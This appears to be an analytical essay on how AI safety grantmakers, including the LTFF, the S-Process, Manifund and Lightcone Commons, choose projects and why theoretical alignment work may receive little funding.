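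The board made 60 awards, to about 59% of the shortlist but less than 8% of all applicants. Most rejections therefore came before the experts' detailed review. By contrast, according to its last detailed report, the LTFF let about 81% of applications through the initial screening and made most of its rejections after a closer look.

Rejecting most proposals at the first stage could be bad for theory. Suppose a funder receives equal numbers of easy-to-judge and hard-to-judge proposals, with the noise levels used earlier (e = 0.5 and e = 2). If it shortlists 13% of them, it keeps about 20% of the easy-to-judge proposals and 5% of the hard-to-judge ones. An expert panel at the second stage can't correct this because it sees only the shortlist. The Alignment Project may have kept a larger share of its theory proposals if its first readers understood theory well.

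The winners do include theorists. UK AISI lists mathematics, learning theory and economics among their fields, and describes three projects to illustrate the range:

- The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are studying how rules, incentives and information could help people control AI systems. This is mainly theoretical.
- Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are testing a training method whose outcomes should follow a known probability distribution. This begins with theory and ends with experiments.
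- LawZero, a nonprofit founded by Yoshua Bengio, is building an AI system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them.

The announcement does not break the 60 awards down by type, and three showcase projects are too few to estimate the share that went to theoretical work. These projects do fit the prediction that reputation helps theorists, since Bergemann and Morris hold named chairs at Yale and MIT, which an official can recognise without following their mathematics.

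### How the S-Process works

The Survival and Flourishing Fund changed the voting rule instead of hiring permanent evaluators. Its S-Process (the S stands for "simulation") lets several evaluators, called recommenders, direct shares of the money without having to agree. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) described the procedure roughly as follows:

1. Each recommender studies the applications and states how valuable an extra dollar would be to each project. The value usually falls as the project receives more money.
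2. Each funder makes similar statements about the recommenders, to show how much money they would entrust to each one.
3. A program simulates the result. The recommenders take turns, and on each turn the program gives some money to the project that the recommender currently values most.
4. The recommenders vote on which topics to discuss, meet, and change their numbers if they change their minds. The program then runs again.
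5. After the last meeting, the funders can adjust the final amounts.

The fund designed its recommendation process to favour projects that at least one recommender is excited about over projects that everyone likes. Funders can also make grants that the process did not recommend.

Recommenders in the S-Process are also short of time. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, writes that the 2026 round had over 200 applications even after a filter removed those without an initial endorsement. Recommenders were supposed to spend 30 hours, or about nine minutes per application. Mowshowitz has taken part four times and always spent longer, sometimes several times as long, but still felt "starved for time". The initial endorsement may be another obstacle for theory, because a theorist has to convince somebody before most recommenders see the application.

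### Two projects under three rules

Suppose three evaluators score two projects on a 10-point scale. Project A gets 6, 6 and 6, and Project B gets 10, 4 and 1. The fund has $60,000, and either project could use all of it.

Project A has an average score of 6 and Project B has 5, so a fund that ranks projects by average score gives all its money to A. If any evaluator can instead approve a project they score at 9 or above, all the money goes to B, because only B has a score that high.

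Under the S-Process, both projects get funding. If the funders trust the evaluators equally, each evaluator directs $20,000. The evaluators take turns giving $10,000 at a time, and the value each evaluator places on a project falls by one point for every $10,000 it has received.

The first evaluator starts with B, which they value at 10, and everyone's value for B then falls by one point. The second evaluator prefers A (6) to B (now 3), and the third also prefers A (now 5) to B (now 0). On their second turns, the first evaluator still prefers B, by 9 to 4, and the other two still prefer A.

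| Rule | Project A (6, 6, 6) | Project B (10, 4, 1) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Highest average | $60,000 | $0 |
| Any evaluator can approve a score of 9 or more | $0 | $60,000 |
| S-Process with equal trust | $40,000 | $20,000 |
| S-Process with half the money entrusted to the first evaluator | $30,000 | $30,000 |

The S-Process still funds B, but with only a third to a half of the money it could use. For a theorist who wanted to work for a year, $20,000 might pay for four months.

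The best rule depends on why the evaluators disagree. If B is a mathematical theory that only the first evaluator understands, that evaluator's 10 is more informative than the average. If all three understand it equally well and their errors are random, the average is more reliable and the 10 is probably partly luck.

With more evaluators, it is more likely that one of them will give a project a 10 by luck. In the model of noisy evaluation, suppose an average project has a true value of 0 and is hard to judge (e = 2). One evaluator has about a 7% chance of forming an impression above 3, but there is a 34% chance that at least one of six will. If the project is easy to judge (e = 0.5), both chances are practically zero. So if evaluators don't discount unreliable impressions, letting any one of them fund a favourite will help hard-to-judge projects, including mediocre ones.

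Although the LTFF used average scores, it leaned, like the S-Process, towards projects that one manager loved when the others were neutral. Comparing the two funds therefore doesn't cleanly separate the effects of consensus from those of individual enthusiasm.

### What one Survival and Flourishing Fund round supported

In the second half of 2023, six recommenders advised the investor Jaan Tallinn and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, on $9.16 million in grants. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, nearly all of the money was general support for organisations. The largest amounts went to the Center for AI Safety ($893,000), the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British policy group ($829,000), and SecureDNA, which works on biosecurity ($803,000).

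The S-Process therefore gave most of its money to the kind of recipient that LTFF managers found hardest to evaluate. It also funded infrastructure, giving $410,000 to Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong, and $564,000 to the LTFF itself. But the S-Process mostly attracts organisations looking for general support, so many of its grants would go to organisations under almost any voting rule.

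Little of the money went to pure theory. Timaeus, which applies singular learning theory to neural networks but also does experiments, received $426,000, and PIBBSS, which brings researchers from other sciences into alignment, received $186,000. These grants and two small ones related to mathematics make up about 7% of the total.

Lightspeed Grants, another programme funded mainly by Tallinn, made its decisions at about the same time and recommended $9.62 million in grants. It had about five evaluators, chosen for their general reasoning ability and networks. Its largest grant, $493,000, was for Orthogonal, a group working on a mathematical approach to alignment. Adding the grants labelled "cognition theory" ($269,200) and "agent foundations" ($100,400) brings the total for clearly theoretical work to about $0.86 million, or 9% of the amount recommended.

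Lightspeed's seven grants with "interpretability" in their names totalled only $0.41 million. Over a period that included the same months, the LTFF gave four times as much to empirical research as to conceptual research, and about half of its empirical grants were for interpretability. Busy generalists can evidently fund theory generously, perhaps because they know people who can vouch for theorists. However, many of Lightspeed's grant labels are too vague to classify, such as "Payor Alignment Research", which received $266,000.

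### Regrantors who decide alone

Manifund gives experts, called regrantors, budgets of $50,000 to $400,000. Each regrantor chooses projects alone rather than through a committee, and publishes the reasons (Richardson, 2025, *Reviewing AI safety regranting*). Manifund argues that individual decisions encourage speculative grants and avoid the problems of committee review. It also says that managers at larger funders and the LTFF, who may be responsible for hundreds of grants, are often too busy to help grantees.

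Manifund's *Where regrantors give* lists 331 grants totalling $5.1 million from 22 regrantors. In the cycle from spring 2025 to spring 2026, they made 146 grants worth $2.0 million, an average of about $14,000, which is well under half the LTFF's average.

Some of these grants are unusual. Two regrantors gave $100,000 for a feature film about people gradually losing power to AI, and one of them and a third regrantor gave $10,000 for an AI safety musical. The largest recipient was Forethought, which studies strategy for a world with superintelligent AI. It received $365,000 from five regrantors, so people who decide alone can still choose the same project.

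Alignment work that was clearly theoretical received about $120,000, or 6% of the money. Of this, $40,000 went to a project on building models of the world that people could use separately from an AI agent. The other $80,000 was for research on acausal interactions, in which agents take account of each other's decisions without communicating. Thomas Larsen, who gave half of the $80,000, wrote that he had asked several people he trusted about the team and that all of them were positive. He had also relied on references when he evaluated grants for the LTFF, so he still needed other people's judgement when working alone.

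Research software did better with regrantors than in the LTFF's records. Regrantors gave about $95,000 for work on Inspect, a toolkit for testing AI models, and on two libraries for interpretability research. One of these libraries, TransformerLens, received three grants, the largest from its creator, Neel Nanda. Similarly, at the LTFF, Bergal found the AXRP interviews easy to support because she used them herself.

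Regrantors also gave $115,000 to Apart Research after the LTFF declined to renew its support. Nearly all of it came from Richard Ngo, who wrote that hands-on experiments were probably the best way to bring people into AI safety. Richardson writes that Manifund's regrantors were also the first funders of Timaeus, though not the largest.

A specialist who decides alone may still turn down work that is hard to judge. *How I'm evaluating corrigibility grant applications* describes how one such grantmaker handled over 100 applications for research on AI systems that let people correct them. The grantmaker thought the only applications that deserved much time were those where they couldn't tell whether the idea was very promising or the applicant was trying to trick them. If they still couldn't tell after trying, they thought they probably shouldn't fund the project, but might recommend it to somebody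 with better taste.

### Lightcone Commons

Oliver Habryka launched Lightcone Commons in 2026 to open a version of the S-Process to more donors. Evaluators list projects in the order they would fund them, and funders can list projects, evaluators or both. If several people want to fund the same project, they split the cost in proportion to their budgets. For example, a funder with $1 million might want a project to receive up to $100,000 in total, while a funder with $3 million wants it to receive up to $150,000. The first funder pays $25,000 of the first $100,000 and the second pays $75,000. The second also pays the remaining $50,000, for a total of $125,000.

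Nobody can veto a grant, and evaluators can ignore applications outside their expertise. This could help theorists if an evaluator specialises in their area, but if none does, perhaps nobody beyond the screening staff will study their proposals. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, by contrast, expected each recommender to look at every application and assigned at least one to investigate it.

The first evaluators included Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, so at least two had a long history with alignment theory. Lightcone Commons expects new evaluators to spend at least 40 to 50 hours getting started and another 20 to 30 hours each quarter. It pays them 2% of the money they direct.

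An evaluator earns more if more funders trust them. Lightcone Commons suggests that funders who don't already trust an evaluator spend about ten hours reading evaluations and watching debates. But a funder with no background in mathematics may find choosing a theorist as hard as choosing a theory, so a theorist who explains ideas well could attract more money than one with better judgement.

Before the first round, Habryka expected funders to distribute $15 million to $25 million. The tentative list included $10 million from Tallinn, if others matched it; about $5 million from Dustin Moskovitz, Coefficient Giving's main donor; and about $2 million from the LTFF. Lightcone Commons has since decided the grants and published a report on the round, but it will take years to learn how the round's theoretical projects turn out.

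Speed could also affect who applies. One commenter said applicants might wait two to five months for a decision. Habryka replied that after the first round the average wait would be about two months, and that he hoped to move to monthly rounds. Funders can also give individuals a budget for immediate grants. If the next round supports the same project, the round's money first repays that budget, so the individuals can take more risks.

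### AI tools for evaluators

There is some evidence that AI tools save evaluators time, but not that they change which research gets funded. Mowshowitz wrote that better tools, including AI, helped a lot in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 round, and that improvements during the round brought big gains. But he still thought the process was breaking down because the number of applications had risen so much.

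One of the fund's tools suggested improvements to recommenders' notes, using a checklist of seven features shared by the most useful past notes. This may help funders understand a recommendation, but it doesn't help a recommender who can't follow a proof.

Lightcone Commons gives evaluators a budget for using language models and lets them choose their own methods. Its staff also give every application several ratings from one to five stars, and the platform adds a score from Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text. A reader asked whether the staff's ratings would direct funding according to the staff's own criteria. The worry is reasonable because reviewers in experiments moved their scores towards ratings they believed came from other people. A low rating from someone who misunderstood a theory could put off evaluators who would otherwise have liked the theory.

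### The Transformative AI Fund

The Transformative AI Fund could be a closer comparison, because EA Funds created it to take over much of the LTFF's role with full-time staff. Its head, Lowe Lundin, has run a consultancy, led an AI grantmaking programme and worked in venture capital. EA Funds was also hiring a full-time grantmaker with enough knowledge of the field to have their own views. Caleb Parikh advises the new fund, although he has argued that part-time practitioners are better at spotting overlooked ideas.

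The fund started with about $1 million. It expects most grants to be below $150,000 and grants above $300,000 to be rare. It promised a first quarterly report before the end of 2026, and future reports will break grants down by cause area and size.

If the new fund supports more or less theory than the LTFF did, its full-time staff may not be the reason. The fund's main aim is to help new organisations get started before much more money reaches the field. A fund with that aim could reasonably prefer a founder who plans to hire ten people over a mathematician who wants to work alone. With $1 million, the fund could also make only ten grants of $100,000, which is too few to estimate an acceptance rate for theorists.

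### Why the comparison is only suggestive

| Funder | Who decided | Period | Clearly theoretical work | Share of money |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LTFF | Part-time managers | May 2023 to March 2024 | $0.35M of $5.36M | 7% |
| Lightspeed Grants | About five evaluators | 2023 | $0.86M of $9.62M | 9% |
| Manifund | Regrantors acting alone | Spring 2025 to spring 2026 | $0.12M of $2.0M | 6% |
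| Coefficient Giving | Full-time staff | 2025 to 2026 | $40M of $351M | 11% |

These shares are too rough to rank the funders. The last row compares Nadeau's recollection with spending over a slightly different period, and he used a different definition of theory. Counting "Payor Alignment Research" as theory would raise Lightspeed's share to 12%. The table does make it less likely that the LTFF's part-time staff were the main reason it supported so little theory, but all four funders could share the same bias.

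Grant size also affects who applies. Coefficient Giving's average grant is around $1.8 million, so its money for theory probably goes mostly to institutes and large teams. A theorist who wanted $20,000 to work alone for a few months could apply to the LTFF or Manifund, but the request would have been below the Alignment Project's £50,000 minimum. Two funders could therefore give the same share to theory while supporting very different people.

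Staff beliefs also affect which projects a funder chooses. If Coefficient Giving's staff think that experiments on current models will reduce risk more than theory will, they will fund more experiments under any voting rule. The field also changed between 2023 and 2026, and Nadeau's figure includes many recent grants, so a similar count two years earlier might have been much lower.

The funders are also not independent of one another. Habryka has worked on the LTFF, Lightspeed Grants and Lightcone Commons. Tallinn's money supported Lightspeed and, through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the LTFF. If these people share a blind spot, it could affect the choices made under every selection procedure.

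A better test would give the same proposals to evaluators who work under different conditions. Lightcone Commons has imported recent applications from the LTFF and Manifund, and it records each evaluator's order of preference. With these records, researchers could compare how specialists and generalists rank the same theoretical proposals. They could then allocate money from the same rankings twice, once by averaging them and once with the S-Process, to see which projects would get more or less money under each method.

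## How far small grants shape what the field works on

The LTFF funded so little of the field's research that any influence it had on what the field worked on probably came from choosing who got a first year of paid work.

### How much money small funds provide

The November 2026 update of the *AI safety funder bulletin* puts the LTFF's giving in 2025 at $1.2 million, down from $3 million in an earlier version. That is about 0.2% of the private AI safety grants in the bulletin for that year. Three other funders support individuals and expect to give $11 million or less in 2026: Manifund, the Berlin-based GTR AI Safety Fund, and BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that started making grants at scale this year. Adding up the bulletin's figures gives these totals:

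| Source | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | $1,000M |
| Other private funders | $150M | $819M |
| Small funds (LTFF or its successor, Manifund, BlueDot, GTR) | $7M | $33M |
| Total | $566M | $1,852M |

The small funds' share is therefore between 1% and 2% in both years. The totals cover governance and training as well as technical research, and they count some money twice, such as Coefficient Giving's support for BlueDot. Many of the figures are best guesses. The 2026 column also includes planned funding, such as $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, which had not published a list of its AI safety grants by November.

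Governments and companies have published no comparable totals. The £27 million for the UK's Alignment Project mixes public and private money, and a joint programme of the American agencies DARPA and the National Science Foundation offers universities about $1.5 million for a year's work. Counting what AI companies pay their own safety researchers would make the small funds' share lower still.

The LTFF used to have more influence on what the field works on. *Technical AI Safety Grantmaking Q+A with Open Philanthropy's Max Nadeau* (2025) puts Open Philanthropy's technical safety grants at $40 million in 2024. The LTFF's technical grants in the eleven months to March 2024 were between 6% and 10% of that amount, depending on whether training and infrastructure are included. Open Philanthropy expected to give over $130 million in 2025, while the LTFF shrank.

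Small funds also make up a larger share of grants than of money. In *Grantmaking for AI safety* (2026), 80,000 Hours guesses that philanthropic funding for AI safety totalled less than $5 billion up to mid-2026, so the LTFF's $35 million is probably around 1% of the total. Public records list a little over 4,500 AI safety grants since 2003, and the LTFF made over 820 grants, so its share of the number of grants could be as high as 18%. However, some of its grants had nothing to do with AI, and the records are incomplete.

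Coefficient Giving does more to influence research than decide which applications to fund. In *Three positive updates I made about technical grantmaking at Coefficient Giving*, one of its grantmakers describes spending most of their time trying to get better proposals by writing calls for projects, suggesting research agendas to promising people and encouraging applicants to be more ambitious. According to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Coefficient Giving also advises dozens of other AI safety funders. If funders' preferences have shaped the field since 2024, Coefficient Giving's probably mattered far more than any small fund's.

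### What researchers work on

Most alignment researchers do experiments. *Roadmap through AI safety programs for early-career technical researchers* estimates that over 80% of full-time safety researchers do empirical work, and that most teams on training fellowships do too. These estimates are one person's impression, but other figures also suggest that most of the work is empirical.

About 620 full-time equivalents worked at technical AI safety organisations in September 2025, according to a rough count from the organisations' websites. About 12 of them, or 2%, were at groups that mainly do agent foundations or other theory. The count includes 90 at Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta combined, which is probably too low. It leaves out many academics and nearly all independent researchers, so it misses many of the people small funds support. At $100,000 a year per person, the LTFF's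 2025 grants would have paid for about 12 full-time researchers.

Conference papers give a more detailed breakdown. A language model read the titles and abstracts of all 55,794 papers accepted at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the main machine learning conferences, from 2019 to mid-2026. It classified 2,328 of them as AI safety papers:

| Topic | Papers | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Interpretability | 657 | 28% |
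| Adversarial robustness and red-teaming (attacks on models) | 584 | 25% |
| Alignment training | 457 | 20% |
| Safeguards | 199 | 9% |
| Scalable oversight (supervising very capable models) | 164 | 7% |
| Agent foundations | 27 | 1% |
| Other topics | 240 | 10% |

Only 10 of these papers credit the LTFF in their acknowledgements, compared with 120 for Open Philanthropy. Most of the growth has come from researchers with no known connection to the specialist safety organisations and funders. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had such a connection, but in 2026 only 150 of 954 did. Most of the papers therefore come from people who probably never applied to a small alignment fund, and they too write very little about agent foundations.

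The conference figures are good evidence that small funds didn't create the field's general preference for experiments. But they probably understate how much theory people do, because machine learning conferences suit experimenters and theorists often publish on discussion sites instead. Even some experimental topics barely appear. Only nine of the 2,328 papers are about AI control, although several safety organisations study it.

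### Why a first grant can matter

Small funds have the most influence just after people finish training. The LTFF said in 2024 that more than two thirds of each MATS cohort usually applied to it. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* has data on 647 former fellows, and shows that only 7% of MATS participants did another fellowship afterwards, compared with 20% of participants in the ERA fellowship. After MATS, people usually chose between a job, a degree and a grant.

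A few grants could change the field at this point. Suppose 100 people finish training, 20 of them theorists and 80 experimenters. Employers hire 4 theorists and 48 experimenters. A small fund then gives grants to 12 of those without jobs, and the rest leave the field.

If the fund supports the same proportion of each group, it pays 4 theorists and 8 experimenters. Theorists then make up 8 of the 64 people who stay, or 12.5%. Their share falls to 6% if all 12 grants go to experimenters and rises to 25% if all 12 go to theorists. At $50,000 each, the grants cost $600,000, about 0.1% of private AI safety giving in 2025.

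In this example, theorists' share falls from 20% to 12.5% even when the fund treats both groups equally, because employers prefer experimenters. The fund's choices matter here only because rejected applicants have no other options.

### From small grants to jobs and organisations

In an appeal for donations, Manifund (2026) describes what happened to some of its early grantees. Joseph Bloom had been doing independent research for six months when two regrantors gave him $25,000 in July 2023, enough for six more. He used the money to release SAE Lens, a software library for working with sparse autoencoders, and also worked with Google DeepMind on Gemma Scope. He now leads the UK AI Security Institute's work on model transparency. His grant therefore helped produce a shared research tool, a kind of work that short individual grants supposedly neglect.

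The singular learning theory group Timaeus got its initial funding, $143,000, from four Manifund regrantors in August 2023. It later merged with Resolution, which received a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving. Manifund calculates that if Manifund's grant had been an investment, it would now be worth $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million budget for all its regranting so far. But this figure is based on how much a later funder was willing to give, and the research could turn out to be worth much more or less. Timaeus also received a larger grant from the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2023, so it might have survived without the Manifund money.

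Small grants can also help start work on a new topic. Rob Long, who studies whether AI systems could be conscious, received $7,200 from a regrantor in October 2023 to spend five weeks on research instead of applying for jobs. A year later he founded Eleos AI, which has raised more than $2 million and has tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 for signs relevant to its welfare.

These cases show that a small grant can come before a career or an organisation, but not how often it does. Manifund chose them while raising money and deliberately picked successes, mostly from the top of a ranking by an AI model. Comparing people who narrowly received a first grant with people who narrowly missed out would show how much the grant affected whether they stayed in the field or changed topic.

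BlueDot is now the most active funder of beginners. By November 2026 it had made 1,276 grants, almost all of them that year, averaging about $7,200. Its smallest grants take about 15 minutes to apply for and five days to decide. Coefficient Giving gave BlueDot $25.6 million in 2025 and has since handed over its own programme for people changing careers. If quick decisions favour projects that are easy to judge, BlueDot's choices could soon affect more people than the LTFF's ever did. Small grants can still be hard to get elsewhere. A 2026 round by grantmaking.ai, an initiative housed at Manifund, funded 33 of 581 applications.

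### Company hiring

Newcomers may choose experimental work because companies want to hire people who do it. In the comments on *AI safety undervalues founders*, its author, who works at MATS, said the programme was increasingly shifting from theoretical to empirical mentors and agendas. MATS mentors increasingly look for people who can carry out research, usually in machine learning, and care less about knowledge of AI safety strategy. The author considers this a good thing.

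A critic in the same discussion blamed employers, arguing that companies hiring machine learning researchers have the most money and some of the most prestigious jobs in the world, so a programme that tries to place its participants will drift towards those companies' needs. The critic also thought that recent participants understood the risks of AI less well than earlier ones, but the author disputed this last point.

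If hiring is the main cause, newcomers' topics should follow changes in job openings and pay, and theorists should leave for companies while they still have grants. If the main cause is that funders can't judge theory, theorists should leave mostly after rejections, and those with secure grants should stay.

### Access to capable models

Better AI models have given experimenters more to study, but the most capable ones are often available only inside companies. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, David Krueger, now a professor at the University of Montreal, says many researchers feel they must work in industry to study state-of-the-art models. Access varies even within companies, and some employees report having little more than academics do.

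If access to companies' private models were the main reason for the field's focus on experiments, independent researchers should do more theory than company staff. But the LTFF's grantees mostly worked independently, and it still made far more empirical grants than conceptual ones. Models that anyone can download could explain this better. If they do, grant applications for experiments should rise soon after a major public release. Experimental papers should also rise among professors who don't need a grant, and who therefore wouldn't be affected by small funds' trouble evaluating theory.

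### Belief that little time remains

A researcher who expects very capable AI within two years has little reason to start a ten-year mathematical programme. Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, told Transformer that such a person might not even want to spend time writing papers. Grantmakers with the same expectation would also prefer quick projects, even if they understood the slow ones well.

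Comparing slow experiments with quick theory could help show whether people avoid some work because they expect AI to advance soon or because the work is hard to evaluate. If the reason is that they expect AI to advance soon, they should avoid even easily judged projects that take years, such as building a large dataset, but still be drawn to a mathematical result that takes three months. If the reason is evaluability, the dataset should get money more easily than the mathematical result. A fund could test this by recording each proposal's expected length separately from how hard its evaluators found it to judge.

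### What mentors and leaders find interesting

Newcomers often work on whatever their mentors propose, and programmes choose the mentors. MATS accepted every mentor who applied for summer 2022 but only 27% of those who applied for winter 2026. Its mentor selection committee may therefore affect newcomers' topics before any grantmaker sees the newcomers' applications.

Small grantmakers are not the only people who make topics fashionable. Transformer reports that Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, blamed the surge in mechanistic interpretability on "the sentiments of Anthropic leadership and associated grantmakers". In a 2024 paper, Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe, who study language models, gave the more ordinary explanation that students need advisers and funders need people to fund. On Hendrycks's account, funders influence the field through their enthusiasm for a topic,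 not because they find it easier to evaluate.

Fellowship project lists could show whether mentors change direction before funders do. *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* (Garg, 2026) collects projects and mentor streams from the public lists of MATS, SPAR, Pivotal and AI Safety Camp and labels each with its research themes. Garg regards each project as a bet by a senior researcher, so the lists are a useful record of what mentors want newcomers to do, though not of what newcomers would have chosen for themselves.

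Labelling earlier years' lists in the same way would help show whether changes in topics appear first in the lists or in the grants. If mentors lead the choice of topics, a topic should become common in the lists before it becomes common among funded projects, and rejected applicants should propose much the same mix of topics as successful ones. If funders are filtering out theory because it is hard to judge, theory should make up a larger share of rejected applications than of accepted ones, even when the applicants have similar records.

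### Disappointing results from ambitious work

Perhaps researchers have learned that ambitious or abstract work is less productive. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Smith and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team moved from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer networks to solving more direct problems and measuring progress with experiments. The team didn't depend on small grants, and its members had salaries and knew the subject well, so a part-time grantmaker's lack of time or expertise can't explain the decision.

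The team was already doing experiments, though, so its change of direction only partly resembles a move away from mathematics. Experts may also share grantmakers' preference for measurable progress.

If theory lost funding mainly because its results were poor, specialists who can follow the mathematics should also have become less enthusiastic about it, and well-known theorists should have lost support along with unknown ones. A major theoretical success should then bring money back quickly. If theory lost funding mainly because it is hard to evaluate, specialists should rate good theoretical proposals more highly than generalists do, and unknown theorists should have lost the most support. The LTFF's support for Wentworth and Kosoy fits the second pattern, but a full comparison would also require data on the applications it rejected, which it has not published.

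AI progress may soon provide another test. *AI safety undervalues founders* predicts that as AI runs more of the experiments, mentors may again value people who understand AI safety strategy. If newcomers then move towards conceptual work while grantmakers are no better at judging it, demand for experimental skills was probably the more important reason they had stayed away.
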